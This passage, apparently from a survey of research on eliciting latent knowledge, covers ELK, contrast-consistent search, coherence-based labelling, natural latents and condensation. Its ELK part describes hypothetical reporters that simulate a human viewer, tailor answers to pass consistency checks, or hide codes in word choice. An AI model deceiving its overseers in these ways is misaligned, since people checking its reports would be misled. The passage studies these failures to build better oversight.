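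A penalty on computation is meant to favour the translator, on the assumption that it can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to combine a great many of them for each answer. The human reasoning behind the training answers may be easy by comparison, which would make the simulator faster. Harder questions could make the translator faster instead, but there are some questions neither could answer, such as what an encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a clever set of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

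They also considered counting the computation the predictor must finish before the reporter can answer. Suppose a thief covers the theft with a fake screen that rips much later. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator must wait until the predictor has worked out whether viewers will notice the rip. A more careful thief can reverse this order by disabling the camera first and stealing the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then work out what viewers will believe before it works out what happens to the diamond. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it has either kind of evidence will answer sooner than the translator but give the wrong answer.

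People could also penalise a reporter for giving inconsistent answers in different cases. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a viewer. However, a reporter could work out which checks people will apply and give answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. It could also need less computation than the translator, since the computation needed to pass human checks depends mostly on the human model and need not grow with the predictor. The researchers consider this argument far from conclusive, so consistency checks may still help.

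In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexamples that defeat them. Some proposals penalised reporters whose answers varied too little, because when two situations produce the same footage but the diamond is safe in only one, the simulator gives the same answer in both and the translator does not. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick a situation that a viewer would consider compatible with the footage, then answering as if that situation were real. Its answers then vary for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

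Other proposals required the answers to be useful to a second AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. A reporter could meet this requirement by hiding a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Another proposal was to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose thieves raise a fake screen in one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth attempt takes 1/512 of a second and may fall between two frames. The translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts alike, while the simulator abruptly changes its answer. But this penalty needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and the predictor's activations may not provide one. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" changes its activations only slightly but may describe a very different situation.

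A single imaginary world can defeat many of these penalties at once. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes one in which the predictor's model is enormous but follows from a few simple laws, people's own model is much smaller and easy to reason with, and no later action can reveal tampering. Such counterexamples show that the penalties do not guarantee a direct translator. Whether ordinary training tends to produce a simulator is a separate question that researchers can study by experiment.

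### A loss based on negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) applies a much simpler consistency check to real language models. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that is consistent with the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both versions. The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word. CCS removes this difference by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and doing the same for "No".

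They then train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", the loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
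|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could reach zero loss by answering 0.5 every time if the loss had no confidence term, or by answering 0 to both versions of every question if it had no consistency term. The loss uses no labels and does not determine which of the probe's two groups of answers means "yes", so for their evaluation the researchers chose whichever assignment was more accurate.

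On ten sets of questions, averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by starting its prompts with wrongly answered questions. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have had knowledge that its answers didn't reflect, but starting the prompts with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

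### Every yes-or-no feature passes

The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would satisfy its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies it. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, according to any rule at all, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

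(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe's answers are h, so a probe for the number of letters has zero loss, just like a probe for the truth. If the questions were about whether mushrooms are poisonous, probes for "red" and "contains the toxin" would both have zero loss.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It uses a corrected confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which treats confidence in a statement's truth and in its falsehood equally. Given any probe and any other set of answers to the same questions, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the two disagree produces a probe that gives the other answers with the same loss. The loss is unchanged because the replacement only reverses the sign inside the first square, and the minimum in the second term is over the same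 four numbers.

These theorems do not imply that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute its output from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and had the probe sort film reviews into positive and negative. They compared the probe with k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most.

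In the first experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts by their last word, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points. In the second experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. All three methods learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. A version of another model that was trained further to follow instructions was more resistant, but it showed the same pattern when Alice repeated her view several times.

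In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company, but it didn't state her opinion on each case. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers here, so a method doesn't always pick up a consistent opinion in the prompt instead of the truth.

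In other tests, PCA made similar predictions to CCS even though it doesn't use consistency. In Burns and colleagues' original experiments, PCA was right 70.1% of the time, 1.1 percentage points less than CCS. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from comparing pairs of statements that differ in their truth, and little from its loss.

A person's opinions can satisfy the loss because someone who thinks a review is positive does not usually also think it negative. More elaborate consistency checks may have the same weakness, since representing the beliefs of many groups and individuals can help a model predict internet text. Farquhar and colleagues caution that their probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking her beliefs. Under either explanation, the method found something other than the truth it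 was meant to find.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a richer form of coherence. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. For a set D of examples x with labels y, the score is

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

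P is mutual predictability, I counts the contradictions between labels, and α sets their relative weight. To find each probability in P, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the prompt and ask the model for the missing label.

Their illustration uses four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Under the model's concept of harmlessness, approving of honesty goes with approving of correct code, so those labels predict each other well. If the model gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.9, P is 4 ln 0.9, or −0.42. If each label in a different set gets 0.6, that set's P is −2.04.

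The researchers started with α = 50, which makes the penalty for contradictions relatively small. One contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, because the sum counts it in both orders. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 would more than offset this. ICM therefore corrects contradictions directly during the search instead of relying on the score to prevent them.

The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T declines over time. With the researchers' settings, the probability of keeping a change that lowers U by 5 is 61% at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth.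 Accepting some of these changes early helps the search escape poor starting labels.

Mutual predictability is closely related to description length. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares it with a score in which the model predicts each label from only the labels before it. Those log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole set, so the labels with the highest score have the shortest description in a code based on the model. For two heads from the randomly chosen coin in the earlier example, predicting them in order takes 1 bit for the first and 0.29 bits for the second. Mutual predictability counts 0.29 bits for each, because each toss has the other as evidence. The difference matters less with many labels, because the model soon has nearly all the evidence it can use. ICM therefore comes close to choosing the labels with the shortest description in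 a code based on the pretrained model, so what that model has learned affects which concept looks simple.

### Results with and without human labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on labels from ICM and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table also gives the accuracy of the best CCS probe.

| Task | CCS probe | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
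| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | Not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. Each human training label came from one person, while each test answer was the majority vote of four people. ICM came closer to the majority view than the individual labels did, but a mistake that most people share would count as correct in this test.

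The blog posts provide a better test because the bloggers reported their own gender. Wen and colleagues recruited five annotators, who judged about 60% of 100 test pairs correctly, compared with about 80% for the model. The annotators' labels never contradicted one another, so checking them for logical consistency would not have revealed that they were often wrong. The model had evidently learned a better concept of how men and women write in this collection than the annotators had.

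The researchers then used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used its scores to train the assistant. They compared this assistant with one trained the same way on high-quality human labels. A separate reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants similar average scores. The ICM version scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. People still wrote the description of what the labels should mean, and the comparison relied on a reward model's scores.

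ICM did no better than guessing on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun". They prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. Labels based on the word "sun" would have been perfectly coherent, but nothing in the prompt or in the model's concept of a good poem led the search to them.

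### How much of the gain comes from coherence?

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested simpler methods on the same tasks. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so this part of the gain presumably came from making the task clearer. A second method repeatedly had the model label examples and put those labels in the next prompt, while enforcing logical consistency. It closed 83–100% of the gap without directly maximising mutual predictability, although repeated labelling may increase it indirectly.

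Coherence is still relevant, because when Wen and colleagues tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random mistakes, the results were substantially worse. But the simpler methods cast doubt on how much the elaborate search adds. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Unlike correct labels, which can teach a model something new, the model's own labels can mainly draw out what it has already learned.

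They had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65%. But the untrained model was right about 75% of the time with a slightly different prompt, so the model still does better than the annotators, though ICM may have contributed little to that advantage.

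A more serious problem affects the task about common misconceptions, which would otherwise be the natural test of whether coherence can overcome mistakes that people share. The consistency check used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that isn't the seat of its national government. The check required the wrong answers, which include London, Rome and Moscow, to have the same label, so if the model was sure that one was wrong, it also labelled the others correctly. Wen and colleagues had found that removing the check made the results on this task only moderately worse, so this leak of the correct labels probably explains only part of the 90.9%.

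### Distractions, one-sided data and questions without answers

These experiments used convenient data, in which true and false examples were about equally common, every question had an answer, and no other feature was more prominent than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these conveniences one at a time. It tested CCS, PCA and repeated prompting with the model's own labels, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. It also tested a probe trained on correct labels for the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that the probe would work on harder tasks.

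The first test used pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense changed them by less than 2. None of these features was related to the right answer, so the size of the effect apparently depends on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

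More natural distractions were harder to avoid. In one dataset, each political statement was true or false and also left-wing or right-wing. Another contained comments from news sites, labelled by whether they were toxic and whether they were sexually explicit. The table shows which of the two features each method's labels matched better when the prompt asked for the less prominent one.

| Method | Prompt asked about factual correctness | Prompt asked about sexual explicitness |
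|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompting | Political leaning | Explicitness |
| CCS | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| PCA | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| Probe trained on an easy task | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| CCS combined with an easy task | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
| Ensemble of random probes | Political leaning | Toxicity, or about equal |
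| Ensemble of PCA directions | Factual correctness | Toxicity, or about equal |

The last three rows show the two remedies that Canavan and colleagues tried. The first combined the CCS loss with correct labels for an easy task, so that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. The second combined 128 or 256 probes, in case one of them detected the right feature even if the most prominent feature was wrong. They weighted the probes either by their agreement with the rest or by their accuracy on the easy task. Ensembles of PCA directions found factual correctness in the political statements, but neither remedy worked on the comments. The researchers also tried the method of *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which normalises clusters of similar activations separately to remove distracting features. It gave no appreciable improvement in the test with the professor.

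The second test varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. If every solution is wrong, the statements that call a solution false are all true and the others are all false. Subtracting the average for each kind of statement should then remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. Surprisingly, CCS and PCA did at least as well with only wrong solutions as with balanced data. With only correct solutions, where the same reasoning applies, both did significantly worse. The probe trained on the easy task was unaffected because it used none of this data.

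In the third test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give the political claims scores midway between its scores for right and wrong solutions. To measure this, they calculated

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for maths and X is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. If right solutions score 1, wrong ones −1 and all political claims 0, the result is 100%. If the political claims also score 1 or −1 in equal numbers, it is 50%. If they all score 3, it is only 18%, because the method has mainly separated politics from maths.

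Every method that lacked correct labels for the task, including both remedies, scored below 60%. Some of them still had a better than 80% chance of scoring a randomly chosen right maths solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, that some unsupervised methods had learned to distinguish politics from maths. Repeated prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are coherent, since one political outlook predicts them all, but that doesn't make them factually correct.

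### The right concept or the most salient one

Coherence can also recover opinions that differ from country to country. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to models that were answering as particular kinds of people. On a global opinion survey, ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for labels from the real answers. Results improved greatly for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for Brazil. Where the method works, the prompt determines whose concept it finds. One model can contain many coherent sets of answers, and they cannot all be true when they disagree about a fact.

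Like compression, coherence can separate a concept from random mistakes, but it can't detect a consistent mistake. If labellers judged mushrooms by colour, their labels would predict one another perfectly. A model trained on books that call red mushrooms poisonous might well produce the same labels without labellers. It would produce better ones only if the question's wording left the toxin more salient to it than the popular belief. Blog authorship appears to be a favourable case, since the model's strongest association with the question was more accurate than the annotators' judgement. The professor's opinion and the political statements are unfavourable cases, even though the prompt explicitly asked for the correct answer.

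Without correct answers for at least some difficult cases, people cannot easily tell which kind of case they have. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may therefore fail without anyone noticing, particularly when people use it to look for wrongdoing they could not have noticed themselves. Its labels would look as coherent as before.

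## Under what conditions must different learners arrive at the same concepts?

People who can't check a model's labels against correct answers could train a second model and see whether it learns the same concept. But two models can predict everything equally well and still differ internally. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem for scientific theories, which can imply the same observations while positing different things to explain them.

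*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example in which a feature is on half the time. In one model, the hidden state has two equally likely values, one that always turns the feature on and one that always turns it off. In another, the hidden state is A three-quarters of the time and B otherwise. The feature is on in two-thirds of the A cases and none of the B cases, so this model also predicts that it is on half the time (3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2). But when the feature is off, the first model has only one possible hidden state, while in the second A and B are equally likely. More observations of the feature would never show which model is right, so we need further assumptions about the models or the data to rule out such differences.

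### A concept that every good explanation contains

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner, Alice, can be sure that her concept is a function of whatever concept another learner, Bob, uses. They assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each learner explains the relation between the observations with a latent variable, and Alice does not know which variable Bob uses.

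Suppose two people each eat half of the same mushroom. Let X₁ be whether the first person falls ill and X₂ whether the second does. If the toxin always causes illness and nothing else does, either both fall ill or both stay well. Whether the toxin is present is then a latent variable that meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable. Someone who already knows that the mushroom is toxic learns nothing about the second person from the first person's illness. The second is redundancy, which means that either observation alone determines the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

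Colour meets neither condition. One in six brown mushrooms is toxic, so the second person's chance of illness after eating a brown one is 17%, but it rises to 100% if the first person falls ill. Toxic mushrooms can be red or brown, so neither person's illness reveals the colour.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let M be a mediator, and let R be a variable that can be calculated from either observation, so that

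R = f(X₁) = g(X₂)

For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. R therefore has one possible value for each value of M, so it is a function of M.

So however Bob explains why the two people fall ill together, his explanation must determine whether the mushroom was toxic. He might think in terms of species and age, or of molecules, but Alice's concept is a function of his. If Bob's latent variable is also natural, his concept and Alice's determine each other, and the two learners have the same concept under different names.

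Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because it is a mediator: someone who already knows X₁ can't learn any more about it from X₂. If Alice's variable has to be a function of any latent variable Bob can choose, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well. It therefore meets both halves of the redundancy condition, and since it already had to be a mediator, it is a natural latent.

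The theorem applies to any learner that explains the relation between the observations, but it doesn't require the learner to represent the natural latent separately. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons why many learners might do so. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system that can pass on only a little information when predicting one part of the world from another. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that must still work after losing any one of its inputs.

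### Gas and coins

In practice, the two conditions usually hold only approximately. Let ε₀ be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still reveal about each other given M, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing X₁ or X₂ alone. Then

H(R|M) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂

Small errors in the conditions therefore lead to only a small error in the conclusion.

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Its temperature satisfies approximate redundancy because measuring any small region gives a very precise estimate of it, and different regions give almost the same estimate. It satisfies approximate mediation because the molecules move chaotically, so the detailed states of two well-separated regions are roughly independent once the temperature is known. A physicist who measures temperature in degrees and one who thinks about the average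 energy of the molecules should therefore be able to translate between their concepts.

They also give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias (its chance of landing heads) is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because someone who saw only the second batch would have an average of just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These make up 6% of the possible coins, and for them the median is almost equally likely to be heads or tails, which gives roughly 0.06 × 1 bit.

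The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This bound includes 0.058 bits for each batch, but the first batch determines its own median exactly, so the true error is at most 0.058 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because a majority of heads could come from a coin that lands heads 55% of the time or 95% of the time, so even given the median, one batch would still carry information about the other. The coin's bias is a perfect mediator, but no finite number of flips reveals its exact value. Coarser rounding makes the bias easier to recover from one batch but leaves more correlation between the batches. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, which is reasonable only if one accepts some error of this kind. The same trade-off affects temperature, but at a precision that hardly anyone would care about.

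Natural latents work better when there are only a few possibilities, as with the earlier coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows the average uncertainty about which coin it is after one batch of tosses.

| Tosses in the batch | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits |
| 9 | 0.005 bits |

The coin's identity is a poor natural latent for two single tosses, but an almost perfect one for two batches of nine tosses. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend combining many observations into a few large groups, partly because their error bound grows with the number of separate observations.

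### Limits of the guarantee

Exact natural latents are rare. One exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observations are independent once that shared value is known. If X₁ is a mushroom's colour and X₂ is whether it makes people ill, no variable meets both conditions. The toxin and the colour are both mediators, since knowing either makes the two observations independent. But knowing the colour leaves an average of 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the toxin, and knowing the toxin leaves an average of 0.36 bits about the colour. A learner who thinks in terms of colour and one who thinks in terms of the toxin could therefore make identical predictions, even though neither concept can be translated exactly into the other.

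The learners must also divide the data into observations in the same way, and the result depends heavily on that division. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are the labels that two people give to the same mushroom, instead of two people's illnesses. Both labellers go by colour, so each label reveals the colour, and the labels are independent once the colour is known. "Red" is now the natural latent, so by the theorem, any learner that explains why the labellers agree must have that concept, even though going by colour is a mistake. The learner needn't have any concept of the toxin.

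Alice's concept can also be hard to find even when it is a function of Bob's. If Bob's latent variable were the position of every atom in the mushroom, it would determine whether the toxin was present, but Alice would still need something like the direct translator in the diamond example to work out the answer. Wentworth and Lorell accept that matching words to latent variables would still be hard work for learners.

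### Notebooks tagged with questions

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observations share, but a person uses many concepts, each relevant to some things and not others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with systems of latent variables. Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk.

Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks remember nothing, so they rely on notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Once a visitor has asked all their questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The clerks can follow any instructions and have unlimited shelf space. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text they fetch.

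Demski's example has one question about fluid mechanics and another about population dynamics, both of which need differential equations. Suppose each subject takes 10 pages and the differential equations take 5.

| Arrangement | Stored | Fetched for one question | Fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete notebook for each question | 30 pages | 15 pages | 30 pages |
| Everything in a single notebook | 25 pages | 25 pages | 25 pages |
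| A notebook for each subject and a shared one for the equations | 25 pages | 15 pages | 25 pages |

The shared notebook is the most efficient option in every case. It contains what the two answers have in common, which makes "differential equations" a useful concept for this desk. If visitors could ask only one question at a time, writing the equations out twice would be just as efficient, and the clerks would have no reason to keep them in a separate notebook.

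Compression concerns only the first column of numbers, so it ranks the single notebook and the set of three equally. In practice it favours the single notebook, because efficient codes can save space by mixing unrelated facts together. A reader then has to decompress everything to learn anything. Demski points out that even the shortest program that produces some data may be an incomprehensible mess, nothing like a scientific theory. Condensation penalises such a program because a reader would have to read a lot of it to answer a simple question.

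### Scoring a set of latent variables

In the probabilistic version of the theory, the answers to the questions are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The latent variables relevant to an answer must together be enough to reconstruct it. One latent variable is "above" another if it has all of the other's tags and at least one more. Clerks who fetch a notebook always fetch the ones above it too, so it needn't repeat anything they contain. For a set of questions A, the conditioned score is

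score(A) = Σ H(latent | all latents above it)

where the sum includes every latent variable with a tag in A. The score can never be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, which is the least information that could be enough to answer the questions. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if its score equals this minimum for every set of questions.

For example, suppose the two people who shared a mushroom each record in a diary whether they fell ill and whether they liked the taste. Half of the mushrooms are toxic, and each person likes half of them, independently of the toxin and of the other person. Each diary contains 2 bits, but the two together contain only 3, because they agree about the illness. A perfect condensation has a 1-bit latent variable for the toxin, tagged with both diaries, and a 1-bit latent variable for each person's taste. Its score is 2 for either diary and 3 for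 both. If the latent variables were instead separate copies of the two diaries, the score for both would be 4.

Eisenstat proves that perfect condensations of the same answers must correspond. Any latent variable in one learner's condensation forms a group with all the latent variables above it. The other learner's latent variables with the same tags determine this group, and vice versa.

The diaries show why the theorem has to include the latent variables above. One learner might store whether the first person liked the mushroom. Another might store whether that person's two diary entries match, meaning that they either fell ill and liked it or stayed well and disliked it. Both condensations are perfect, but knowing only whether the entries match gives no information about whether the person liked the mushroom. Anyone who also knows whether the mushroom was toxic can work out each learner's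 stored fact from the other's.

An approximate version of the theorem covers condensations that are nearly perfect. In these condensations, information may leak from one latent variable into its neighbours, so recovering one learner's concept can require a slightly larger group of the other learner's concepts.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests that there is a universally correct way to represent things, and prefers to describe what different minds have in common. Demski replies that Eisenstat's own mathematics gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables. But those variables are correct relative to a list of questions. For example, an information desk asked only about mushroom labels would not need a notebook on the toxin.

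### How condensation relates to natural latents

In 2026, researchers worked out several connections between natural latents and condensation. A natural latent gives a simple condensation in which the latent is tagged with every observation and each observation is also stored separately. The extra storage this requires is at most the sum of the errors in mediation and redundancy, so an exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation.

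Conversely, for any group of observations in an approximate condensation, the latent variables relevant to at least two of them together form a weak natural latent, which one can approximately recover from the group even when any single observation is missing. If almost no information is shared only within a smaller part of the group, then each observation is enough by itself and the result is an ordinary natural latent. A single condensation can therefore contain many natural latents at different levels. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's.

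Another result separates the extra cost of an imperfect condensation into two parts:

score(A) − H(answers to A) = (dependence between latents that the ones above don't explain) + H(latents | answers to A)

The first part corresponds to a failure of mediation and the second to a failure of redundancy. Both appear when we try to condense the mushroom example, using "Does it make people ill?" and "What label does it get?" as the two questions.

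| Arrangement | Score for illness | Score for the label | Score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest conceivable | 1 | 0.97 | 1.36 |
| Toxin for illness, colour for the label | 1 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
| Toxin for both questions, with colour added for the label | 1 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Colour for both questions, with the toxin added for illness | 1.36 | 0.97 | 1.36 |

Separate notebooks for toxin and colour require 0.61 extra bits when somebody asks both questions, because the two properties are correlated and neither notebook is above the other. If the toxin notebook is tagged with both questions, someone who asks only about the label has to fetch 0.39 extra bits about the toxin that the label doesn't reveal. Making colour the shared concept has the same disadvantage for someone who asks only about illness. No arrangement is perfect for these two questions, so the exact theorem doesn't apply, and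 two sensible learners could organise their knowledge differently.

### Cases that condensation does not yet cover

Partial overlap of this kind is one of several obstacles to a perfect condensation. Another arises when two switches are set at random and a lamp is on if their positions differ and off if they match. Any two of the three facts (the position of each switch and whether the lamp is on) are independent, but together they determine the third. The three facts therefore contain only 2 bits of information, while a separate notebook for each would bring the total to 3. A shared notebook doesn't help, because no two of the facts have any information in common to put in it.

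The version of the theory that uses strings of symbols has a further difficulty. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. A compressor can store 1,000 such bits in about 881. But if each bit has its own notebook, each notebook needs at least one symbol, so the total is still 1,000. Grouping the bits would allow compression, but reading a single bit would then require fetching the whole group.

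Eisenstat has proposed looser conditions under which two learners' latent variables should still correspond, but these conditions don't yet handle some natural examples. One is a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by one step at a time. A learner can describe the walk by first recording the position at a time near the middle, then at times near the middle of each half, and so on. Another learner might choose slightly different times at every stage. Both descriptions are reasonable, but their latent variables don't match one to one. At most, one could hope to nearly determine each of one learner's variables from a few of the other's.

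Visual scenes pose a related problem. The shape of a tree affects many points in an image, and the shape of one branch affects fewer. The looser conditions hold if we can infer the tree's shape from points outside the branch, which is plausible for a twig. If the branch is nearly as large as the tree, those points may not be enough, and then the theory doesn't guarantee that two learners will separate "tree" from "branch" in the same way.

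Demski also doubts that condensation is a good model of thinking, since it ignores how much computation is needed. The assumption that visitors ask several questions at once is important for the theorems, but Demski finds it hard to justify on other grounds. One could treat "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" as a single question. If the clerks could then choose notebooks freely for each question, the most efficient method would be to write a separate compressed answer to every possible question. Penalizing storage as well as retrieval would prevent this, but nobody has yet worked out that version of the theory.

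### Why unstructured data are not enough

Statisticians study a similar problem called identifiability. They assume that hidden factors generated the data and ask whether unlimited data would be enough to determine those factors. Without further assumptions, the answer is usually no.

Suppose that pictures of a ball vary in two ways, the ball's size z₁ and its brightness z₂. Both are measured on scales where they follow independent normal distributions with variance 1. Now define two new factors:

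z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The factors z₁′ and z₂′ are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and together they determine the size and brightness. A learner that used them could therefore generate exactly the same pictures with the same probabilities, even though each of its factors mixes size and brightness equally.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proved a general version of this result for independent factors. Without assumptions about both the models and the data, no method is guaranteed to separate the true factors. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, the original and the mixed factors fit the data equally well, so more data of the same kind can't help. A method could still succeed in practice if its built-in biases happen to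 suit the data.

Squires and Ravikumar offer a general way to work out how much ambiguity remains, which is to find every change of concepts that would go undetected. A change goes undetected if the changed concepts still have an allowed probability distribution and the function that turns concepts into data, once adjusted to compensate, is still of an allowed kind. The mixture of size and brightness meets the first condition because independent normal distributions look the same after a rotation. It meets the second if any reversible function is allowed. To remove the ambiguity, researchers have to restrict the distributions, the functions or both.

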